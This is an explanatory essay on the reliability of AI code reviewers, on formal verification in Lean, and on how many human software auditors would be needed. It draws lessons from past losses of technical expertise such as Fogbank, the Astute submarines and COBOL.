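The reviewer raises the share of correct code from 83% to 91%, but about a third of its rejections are false alarms. Earlier models seem to have produced more false alarms, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models frequently marked correct code as faulty.

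The 45% figure probably overstates how many real faults Claude missed. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Without those 32, too few changes remain to show reliably that more effort helps.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real defects from 11 open-source projects. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, so a company could be pleased with a reviewer that misses most defects. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

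The projects had already merged all of these defects, so any human reviewers had missed them. Finding a third of them is a substantial gain, though nobody should rely on an AI reviewer alone.

Part of the contrast between these results and the HAWK attack comes from a difference in spending. Claude's reviews of the Django changes cost about 12 cents each at high effort, so the HAWK attack cost as much as 830,000 such reviews. At low effort a review cost 4 cents, and Claude accepted 67% of the wrong changes. But spending more does not always help much, since high effort caught only one more wrong change than medium. A company that wants an AI to search as hard as it did for HAWK has to decide which parts of its software are worth the expense.

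### How often AI's changes meet a maintainer's standard

Projects would need less auditing if AI wrote code that their maintainers could safely accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures how close AI is to doing this. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 experienced open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and all others receive a weighted grade.

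Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the October launch, 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are average grades, so they don't show what share of changes a maintainer would merge. But no solution can score more than 100%, so if all tasks count equally, an average of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the solutions met every essential requirement. Up to 54.5% may have failed at least one.

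Human-written code does not always pass review either. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Cognition also found faults in code that people had approved. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change that the project originally merged, and in one case an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged version.

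A good developer would infer many of FrontierCode's requirements. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. The agent that wrote the invoice function failed to make this kind of inference.

### A proof for a small function

A proof offers more certainty than a reviewer's opinion. Suppose a company wants to calculate how much a customer still owes after making a payment:

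```python
def remaining(balance, payment):
    if payment >= balance:
        return 0
    return balance - payment
```

Formal verification of this function takes three steps.

1. Someone writes the specification. For all whole numbers *balance* and *payment* that are zero or more, if the payment is smaller than the balance, the payment plus the result must equal the balance. Otherwise the result must be 0.
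2. A person or an AI writes the proof. If the payment is at least as large as the balance, the function returns 0, as the specification requires. If it is smaller, the function returns *balance* − *payment*, and *payment* + (*balance* − *payment*) = *balance*. Every possible pair of numbers falls into one of these two cases.
3. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the function's last line were `payment - balance`, no valid proof would exist and the checker would reject any attempt.

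The checker makes the proof's author irrelevant, since a valid proof from a careless AI is as good as one from an expert.

The function still has a problem. A customer who pays $120 on a $100 invoice owes nothing, as the specification requires, but the company has no record of the extra $20. Someone who knows that customers sometimes overpay has to notice this and add a rule about credit.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

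On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It has 17 million lines, which would take one person more than eight working years to read at 1,000 lines an hour.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members confirmed that the code compiled and ran several independent checkers on it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the fastest checker took under four minutes on a powerful computer. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI agent, but nobody had to trust the agent because anyone could repeat the checks.

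People did have to confirm that the proof was of the right statement. That statement takes two lines in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and means the following:

- for every complex number *s*: if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Here *ζ* is the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib also defines. Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked the statement carefully. The community put it in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

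This precaution matters because, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns, anyone can write a different statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

- for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

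This statement looks right, but it is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof passes and nothing looks wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

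Proof checkers need experts too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. Breitner, who works on Lean, created a new checker with a proof that it can never accept a false result. Very few people could have built it, but everyone who uses Lean can benefit.

### Why most software has no exact specification

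Some software has a purpose that can be stated as precisely as a mathematical conjecture. A presentation from the Lean project (2026) describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects people's privacy in published statistics. A formula defines how often each number should appear, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that the program follows it.

A billing system has no such formula. Its rules come from contracts, tax law and old arrangements, like the one that lets an accountant pay the bills of three subsidiaries. Some exist only in people's heads, and others change while developers are still writing the code. An exact specification would also have to describe the databases and other programs the system depends on.

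Long specifications also need auditing. Even in mathematics, one AI-generated proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to a post on the Xena blog. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A complete specification of a billing system could be as long as the program, so reading it instead of the code might save little work.

AI could draft the specification from an ordinary request, but the request may have several meanings. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and gives examples of AI translations into Lean that changed the meaning. The impossibility result concerns the hardest cases, and an AI can often ask the user what they meant, though someone still has to know the answer.

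A company can avoid much of this difficulty by proving only the rules that matter most, for example that nobody can open an invoice without permission from the account's owner. A page of such rules might cover the worst dangers, and a few people could check it thoroughly. Tests and reviewers would have to cover everything else. AI may make these proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, discusses this prospect in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026).

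### Blind spots that reviewers share

A human reviewer can be worth having even if an AI reviewer is better. Suppose a person misses 30% of faults and an AI misses 20%. How many get past both depends on how often they miss the same ones. Out of 1,000 faults, the AI misses 200:

| Share of those 200 faults that the person also misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 30%, if their misses are independent | 60 (6%) |
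| 50% | 100 (10%) |
| 100%, if their misses fully overlap | 200 (20%) |

The weaker human reviewer catches 140 of the 200 faults the AI misses if the two miss faults independently, but none if their misses fully overlap.

Pereira and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers and people miss many of the same defects. Their best AI reviewers missed about two-thirds of the defects that people had let through. If the same held for a person who misses 30% of faults, the person and the AI together would miss about 20% (30% × ⅔). Better models should reduce this figure, and the defects that people missed were probably harder than average.

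The failures of an AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it may overlap more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family may fail on the same things because they learn from much the same material. Without a specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. The invoice function is consistent with itself and with the request, so neither the code nor the request shows that a rule is missing.

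Repeating a review with the same model does little to help. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Claude's reviews, each verdict matched the original. Memorization can also be a problem. Claude had apparently seen many of Django's official fixes in training, and when a review relied on memory of them, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder cases might explain the difference, but a model that has memorized the correct fix may fail to detect that the code under review is different.

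A different model may catch more errors in AI-generated work than the model that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text. Two separate reviews by the model that had generated the work found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

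Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If this also applies to code review, better models will leave fewer faults, but a second AI will be less likely to catch those that remain. This is a reason to keep some human reviewers even after AI outperforms them on average.

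An AI can still benefit from reviewing its own code. The models in *Broken by Default* recognised most of the flaws in programs they had written. The benefit seems to depend on how much checking the model did while writing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude had already caught the errors that a second look could find.

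### Who judges the reviewer and answers for the result

An AI reviewer's report is only useful if someone can tell how far to trust it. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because researchers could run it. Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data, but that attack needs far too much data for anyone to run. Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it worked. They were not cryptography experts, and specialists might have been quicker.

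A report that finds nothing is even harder to judge. In its first runs on AES, Claude concluded that no improvement was possible. A researcher rejected this and repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, and it then found the attack. An inexperienced manager might have taken the first answer as proof that the method was sound.

Testing AI reviewers also takes expertise. When Shen and colleagues rechecked which of their 90 changes were correct, they reversed their judgment on 11. A few experts can do this work for thousands of companies, as Cognition's 20 or so developers did for coding agents. But no public test includes the unwritten rules of a particular company's billing system, so each company also needs someone who can test the reviewer on its own code.

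People and AI may judge code best together. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that AI models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, but teams of people and models did so less often.

Responsibility is a separate reason to keep human auditors. If a company exposes its customers' invoices, it has to explain what went wrong and decide whether to shut the service down. The law can hold the company liable even if nobody there understands its software. That liability gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't help it judge whether the next release is safe. Someone has to know what the system is meant to do, which checks it has passed and what those checks could have missed. That person doesn't have to read every line, just as nobody had to read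 all of the Riemann proof.

### How many human auditors would be enough

AI reviewers could greatly reduce the time experts spend on routine reading. In the example of 1,000 Django changes, the AI rejected 139. Suppose an expert read those and a random 5% of the 861 it accepted, to measure how many faults it missed. The expert would read 182 changes instead of 1,000.

This arrangement is safe only if the AI misses few enough wrong changes. At the miss rate Shen and colleagues measured, the AI would let through 76 of the 167 wrong changes, and the small sample would catch only a few of those. An expert who read all 1,000 changes and missed 30% of the wrong ones would let through 50. If the AI's miss rate fell to 20%, it would let through about 33. The company would then be safer with the AI than with the expert, and safer still with both.

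Suppose the 3,000 experts in the hypothetical country spend 80% of their time on routine review, and AI reduces that work to 18% of its present amount. They spend the other 20% on work that AI does not reduce, such as writing specifications, investigating serious flaws and testing the AI reviewers. Both kinds of work grow in proportion to the amount of code.

| Amount of code | Experts needed without AI reviewers | Experts needed with AI reviewers |
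|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Twice as much | 6,000 | 2,100 |
| Three times as much | 9,000 | 3,100 |

If entry permanently fell by a fifth, the country would eventually have 2,400 experts. With AI reviewers, they could audit twice as much code, but not three times as much. This result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can take over. If AI also halved the time needed for the harder work, 2,200 experts could audit three times as much code.

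If AI keeps improving, a fall in the number of people entering software careers is therefore unlikely to cause a shortage of routine reviewers. Auditing would still need two groups of people. Every organisation that depends on its own software needs at least one or two people who know what that software should do and can express it as exact rules. Most of them could be good programmers with long experience of the organisation rather than leading security experts. A much smaller number of specialists would maintain the proof checkers, investigate flaws in widely used software such as PHP and decide whether an AI's surprising discovery is real. A country might need only a few hundred of these specialists, but their skills take the longest to learn.

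Future specialists would have less routine code to learn from, but the 139 changes the AI rejected could provide some of the practice they need. About a third of those changes are correct, so juniors would have to work out which of the AI's complaints were justified and explain why to a senior. They would also need to review changes the AI accepted, because they wouldn't learn to find the faults it misses from its rejections alone.

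## Earlier cases of lost technical expertise

A country that needs only a few hundred specialist auditors could lose many of them without noticing until a problem arose that only they could handle. Governments and companies have let small groups of experts disappear before, and some later had to rebuild the lost knowledge.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American and British submarines. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. They stopped when the last W76 was built, and Y-12 later dismantled the buildings where it was made, except for a small pilot plant.

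In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, began a programme to keep the W76 warhead in service for decades longer, and needed new Fogbank, a material used in the warhead. By then the agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

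NNSA recognised the problem at once and planned to open a new factory by March 2005, leaving about two years to practise before the first warhead was due. Meanwhile, it would experiment in the pilot plant and consider an easier substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, and the pilot plant lost its funding in 2003 and got only part of it back. NNSA also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident of making Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

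In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains that engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warhead needed the missing impurity, so they had to change the process to restore it. Better records would not have helped if the original workers had never known that the impurity mattered.

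Problems producing Fogbank cost NNSA $69 million. Less than a third of that, $22 million, went to relearning how to make the material. NNSA spent another $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had no warheads to assemble.

People still disagree about whether this was a case of lost expertise. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that the department had not lost its crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. GAO's account partly supports both views. NNSA had lost the knowledge, but it had seven years' warning, and the delay in opening the factory was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warheads. With another year to practise, NNSA might have relearned the skill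 on schedule.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had predicted this kind of difficulty in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of Soviet physicists, who had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs but needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the example doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge.

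Fogbank involved a loss of manufacturing skill, but GAO also described a failure of oversight in the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb. The Air Force officer responsible for overseeing NNSA's work lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job, and did not alert the Air Force to serious concerns about the tests. The Air Force objected only when NNSA was preparing for full production. NNSA agreed to do more tests, but they were due to finish a year after the last refurbished bomb had returned to the stockpile.

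Expertise alone would not have been enough, because reviewers at another weapons laboratory recommended more tests before production and NNSA went ahead anyway to meet its schedule. Software auditors can have the same problem if they find a flaw but cannot stop a release.

### The Astute submarines

Britain's Astute programme lost both the people who built submarines and the people who checked them. In a study for the Ministry of Defence, the research organisation RAND examined what went wrong.

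Until the 1990s, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the Royal Navy had hundreds of engineers and designers working on nuclear submarines. They drew up the initial designs, and about 50 officials at the shipyard in Barrow checked the construction. The end of the Cold War delayed the next class of submarine, and almost 20 years passed between the design of the previous class and that of Astute. Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The shipyard built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some people in work but gave them little practice in building submarines.

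The ministry's loss of expertise was more deliberate. Governments wanted a smaller state and believed that private companies could manage the risks more cheaply. The ministry abolished the organisations that had overseen construction, cut its staff at the shipyard from about 50 to four, and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off". It expected its experts to move to the contractor, but many had already retired or changed careers. The contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine.

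Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £2.4 billion contract for three submarines in March 1997. The contract included about 13,000 technical requirements, some of them confusing or contradictory, and neither side had enough experienced people to settle the questions they raised. Some payments depended on how much pipe and cable the shipyard had installed, so workers installed it before the design was ready, then had to rip it out and redo the work. A software company that rewards developers for the amount of code they merge could make the same mistake.

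The scale of the problem emerged only after more than five years, in August 2002, when the programme turned out to be over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. Nobody had seen how far behind it was because the ministry had so few people at Barrow and the contractor knew so little about its own progress.

Britain recovered mainly by borrowing expertise. About 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, began helping in 2003. Most of them worked from the United States over a secure data link, and an Electric Boat employee eventually ran the project at Barrow. The ministry also rebuilt its own team there to more than 30 people. By 2009 the estimated cost was still £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

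Lost expertise was only part of the cause. The ministry and the contractor had also agreed on an unrealistic price and wrongly expected new design software to save money from the start, though experienced people might have recognised both mistakes. RAND's main criticism is that neither side allowed for the cost of rebuilding skills after such a long gap.

Some of the missing knowledge still existed in Britain. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the navy's submarines, could have helped test the first Astute, but they worked for a different company and nobody brought them in. A few months after the launch, an oil pump failed and damaged two of the submarine's generators.

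Rebuilding the shipyard's workforce took much longer than borrowing one. The workforce has since recovered to around 10,000, and the shipyard has a £25 million skills academy, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Astute lessons for Australia's AUKUS submarine workforce*.

### COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that many governments and banks still depend on. The programmers who know it best learned it decades ago, when it was a normal choice for business software. Younger programmers had little reason to learn it, since newer languages offered more jobs and better prospects.

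All American states once used COBOL to handle unemployment benefits, and 22 had replaced it by 2020. The remaining states had little trouble with their old systems in normal times. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) reports that before the pandemic, states using COBOL had a smaller share of very late payments than the others.

In March 2020, millions of people lost their jobs, and Congress changed who could claim unemployment benefits and how much they received. States needed programmers who could quickly alter the old COBOL code that handled claims, and there weren't enough. *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked at a daily press conference for volunteers who knew COBOL. Some retired programmers went back to work, but too few to meet the demand.

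Navarrete compared states whose unemployment benefit systems ran on COBOL with other states, before and after the COVID-19 emergency began in March 2020. The share of claims paid more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. Credit and debit card spending also fell by 2.8 percentage points more in those states between mid-March and the end of the year. Navarrete estimates that the old systems reduced national output by at least $40 billion.

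Not all of that cost came from the programmer shortage, because states with COBOL also tended to have worse websites, older computers and more manual work. In Wisconsin, rejected claims rose to more than 250,000, from between 50,000 and 100,000 in earlier years, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. More COBOL programmers alone would not have cleared that backlog. COBOL states also leaned Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, which could have reduced spending. Navarrete adjusts for how each state voted in 2016, but this may not remove the whole difference.

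The states' old unemployment systems also limited what Congress could do. Many policymakers wanted to replace a larger percentage of each person's lost wages, but the systems could not have made that change quickly. Congress instead gave every claimant an extra $600 a week, and most then received more than they had earned at work.

The skill in short supply was maintenance, which involves both writing code and checking it. To change a rule in an old program safely, a programmer has to read the existing code and work out what else depends on that rule. Programmers had been adding to Wisconsin's system for 50 years, and it had about 8.6 million lines of code.

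GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement, eight of which use outdated languages. Two of the systems, at the Treasury, are 51 and 59 years old and run on COBOL and a lower-level language. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them. Agencies had complete replacement plans for only three of the 11 systems.

### Airline pilots and manual flying

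Pilots can get out of practice without leaving their jobs. Autopilots fly most of a normal airline flight, so pilots get few chances to fly by hand, especially at high altitude.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew pulled its nose up until it stalled, and they did not recover control. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have learned the skill rather than lost it.

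In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. This costs little because pilots can practise on ordinary flights and in the simulators that airlines already use. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew manually.

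*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested which skills fade. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

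The experiment tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier test to compare them with, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. But it suggests that a programmer who supervises agents may remember how to write a function long after losing the habit of keeping track of what the whole system is doing. The fall in doctors' detection of growths after they began using AI, described earlier, may have been a similar loss of attention. Practice for code auditors should therefore include tracing faults through a large program, as well as writing code without AI.

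### American accounting

Financial auditing is the closest of the five cases to code auditing, since its purpose is to check other people's work. American colleges awarded almost 80,000 accounting degrees in 2015–16 but about 65,000 in 2021–22, according to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Technology and finance companies offered better starting pay, and accounting firms were known for long hours. Most states also required 150 credit hours of study for a licence, which usually meant a fifth year at college.

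The accounting researcher John Barrios compared states that introduced the requirement for an extra year of study at different times. He found that it reduced the number of new accountants by about 15% and deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under the new rule had no better careers than those who had qualified without it. A smaller intake of programmers could likewise exclude future experts as well as weaker candidates, although a costly extra year deters people for different reasons than fear of automation does.

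Fewer people entering accounting may also have affected audit quality. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator, re-examines a selection of audits every year. The share of these audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion rose from 34% in 2021 to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024.

A shortage of staff could explain the rise, but so could remote work and high turnover after the pandemic. The regulator picks many audits to inspect because they look risky, so the figures don't represent all audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The improvement in 2024 came too soon for new recruits to have become experienced auditors, so falling entry can't be the whole explanation.

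Accounting is the best test of whether a shortage corrects itself. Firms raised starting salaries, and Ohio and other states created routes to a licence that don't require a fifth year of study. Undergraduate enrolment in accounting rose by about 12% in the year to spring 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Higher pay probably helped, but so may the shorter route and the weak job market for junior programmers.

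Accounting firms still need beginners to do much of the work, so a shortage of them gives firms a reason to hire beginners and pay them more. Software companies may not have that reason.

### Losses that did no harm

Stories of lost expertise are a biased sample, because people seldom write about a skill that nobody missed. Suppose 100 organisations each lose a specialised skill and ten suffer serious harm. If people write about 80% of the harmful cases and 2% of the harmless ones, there will be about eight stories of harm and two of harmless loss. A reader would conclude that losing a skill usually causes serious harm, although it did so in only ten of the 100 cases.

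Some stories of lost expertise also spread because they are useful in arguments. According to *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the anti-nuclear-weapons group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, supporters of new warhead designs used Fogbank to argue for them. The group replied that restoring production had only required giving it some priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who hoped for disarmament, thought that losing such knowledge could be good. The story also reached programmers through *Chasing Fogbank*, a magazine column by Desmond (2016).

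GAO's audit describes another lost skill. The B61 bomb needed a special plastic that NNSA no longer made. The agency tried and failed to develop a replacement, which added $11 million to the programme's cost. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out reusing the old plastic, and NNSA found enough of it in bombs it was taking apart. The loss did little harm, but mostly through luck, as the government had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

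Airlines gave up flight engineers more safely. These crew members monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems on many airliners, until manufacturers automated most of that work in new aircraft. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely without an engineer. The profession gradually disappeared from passenger flights, while flying continued to get safer. Other improvements contributed to that and could have masked a small harm, but there was no sign of a large one.

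Losing an old skill is dangerous mainly when the technology that requires it is still in use. The loss of flight engineers did little harm because airlines were retiring the aircraft that needed them. Flash expertise also declined with little harm because demand for it fell as quickly as the supply. COBOL programmers, however, retired while states still depended on their systems. In 2020, the 22 states that had replaced COBOL in their unemployment benefit systems paid claims faster than the states that had not.

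Recorded cases can also understate the harm from lost expertise, because nobody writes about flaws that weakened auditors never found. The Fogbank loss was easier to notice because NNSA could see that it had no usable material.

### What exposed the losses and what repaired them

| Case | Skill in short supply | What exposed the problem | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Making | An attempt to restart production | Experiments and more time |
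| Astute | Making and checking | A review five years into the contract | American designers and more ministry staff |
| COBOL | Maintaining | A sudden surge in claims | Returning retirees and replacement systems |
| Manual flying | Taking over from automation | Rare emergencies | Regular practice |
| Accounting | Checking | Unfilled jobs and yearly inspections | Higher pay and a shorter route to a licence |

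In most of these cases, the loss of expertise was hard to notice during ordinary work. Old warheads stayed in service after Fogbank production stopped, and COBOL systems paid claims on time until the rules and the number of claimants changed at the same time. This fits Rohde's argument that companies replacing programmers with AI may not notice the loss until something breaks, though Rohde offers no new data.

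Accounting had an earlier warning because inspectors repeat some of the work every year. Most software has no equivalent. A regulator or insurer could have independent experts re-audit a random selection of important programs each year and publish the share in which the first auditors had missed a serious flaw. If that share rose, people would have a warning that audit capacity was falling before a disaster revealed it. As with the accounting figures, though, the share could also rise because the inspectors had become stricter.

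Documents helped in every case but did not replace people. NNSA had some records of how to make Fogbank, and the Astute submarine project had 13,000 requirements. States with COBOL systems had the complete program but still had to find people who could change it safely. Cases where documents were enough probably caused no crisis and so went unreported.

Money worked best where there were still people to hire. It brought American designers to the Astute programme within months of the new agreement, and higher pay probably helped attract accounting students within a few years. No salary could have produced many experienced COBOL programmers in April 2020. Among the earlier trades, higher pay didn't restore the number of teamsters either, while the supply of radiologists held up because hospitals never stopped training them.

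### Where software differs

Code is easier to preserve than a manufacturing process. Y-12 had dismantled most of its Fogbank buildings, but Wisconsin still had all 8.6 million lines of its benefits system. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour could read them all once in a little over four working years. A team with good AI tools could find the relevant parts much faster.

But code records what a program does and not always why. A strange rule in a benefits system might be a mistake, or it might carry out a court ruling from 1987. An AI tidying the program could remove the rule, much as the engineers removed the impurity from Fogbank. If nobody had recorded the reason for the rule, someone reading the code could not tell whether it was a mistake.

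Such an error is easier to catch in software, because a state can run the old and new programs on the same claims and compare the results. NNSA could not do a similar test with a complete warhead, because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. If the strange rule affects one claim in 10,000, then running 500,000 old claims should produce about 50 differences. Someone would still have to decide which program was right for each difference, and the comparison would miss any rule that none of the old claims had triggered.

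Far more people also know the basics of programming. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American weapons designers at no more than a few dozen. American colleges still have hundreds of thousands of computing undergraduates, even after the decline. Few of them could audit a payment system today, but a company that needed auditors could train people who already know how to program. A good programmer can learn the basics of COBOL in weeks, though learning how a particular state's benefits system works takes much longer.

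Particular specialities can be short of people even when there are many programmers overall. Millions of people were programmers when New Jersey appealed for help. Computing graduates won't automatically replace the few people who maintain a proof checker or an old operating system, because employers have to pay someone to learn that work before the current experts leave.

AI may be able to supply much of the missing knowledge. It has been trained on far more code than any person could read, and it can explain an old COBOL program to someone who has never used the language. *The mainframe moment* (Miller, 2026) reports that new AI coding tools set off a sharp market reaction in February 2026 because they might greatly speed up the replacement of COBOL systems. Experts also warned of risks to the industries that rely on those systems. If AI can move a state's benefits system to a modern language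 and people can check the result, the shortage of COBOL programmers will matter much less.

AI can also help preserve unwritten knowledge. Before an expert retires, it could go through the program with her and ask about every rule that has no obvious purpose. Similar interviews would have taken little effort at Y-12. They would still miss knowledge the expert didn't realize she had, such as the importance of an impurity, so her successor should also maintain the system with her for a while.

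Britain could borrow submarine designers from the United States, which had kept designing nuclear submarines while Britain had stopped. Software auditors would be harder to borrow, because AI coding tools are spreading through many countries at once and computing courses are losing students in both Britain and the United States. If companies everywhere stopped training auditors because they relied on the same few AI models, no country would have spare experts to lend when those models failed. Governments could guard against this by paying a few teams to keep auditing difficult code themselves, including some work without AI. RAND similarly argues that governments should weigh the cost of keeping submarine designers at work between projects against the cost of starting again.
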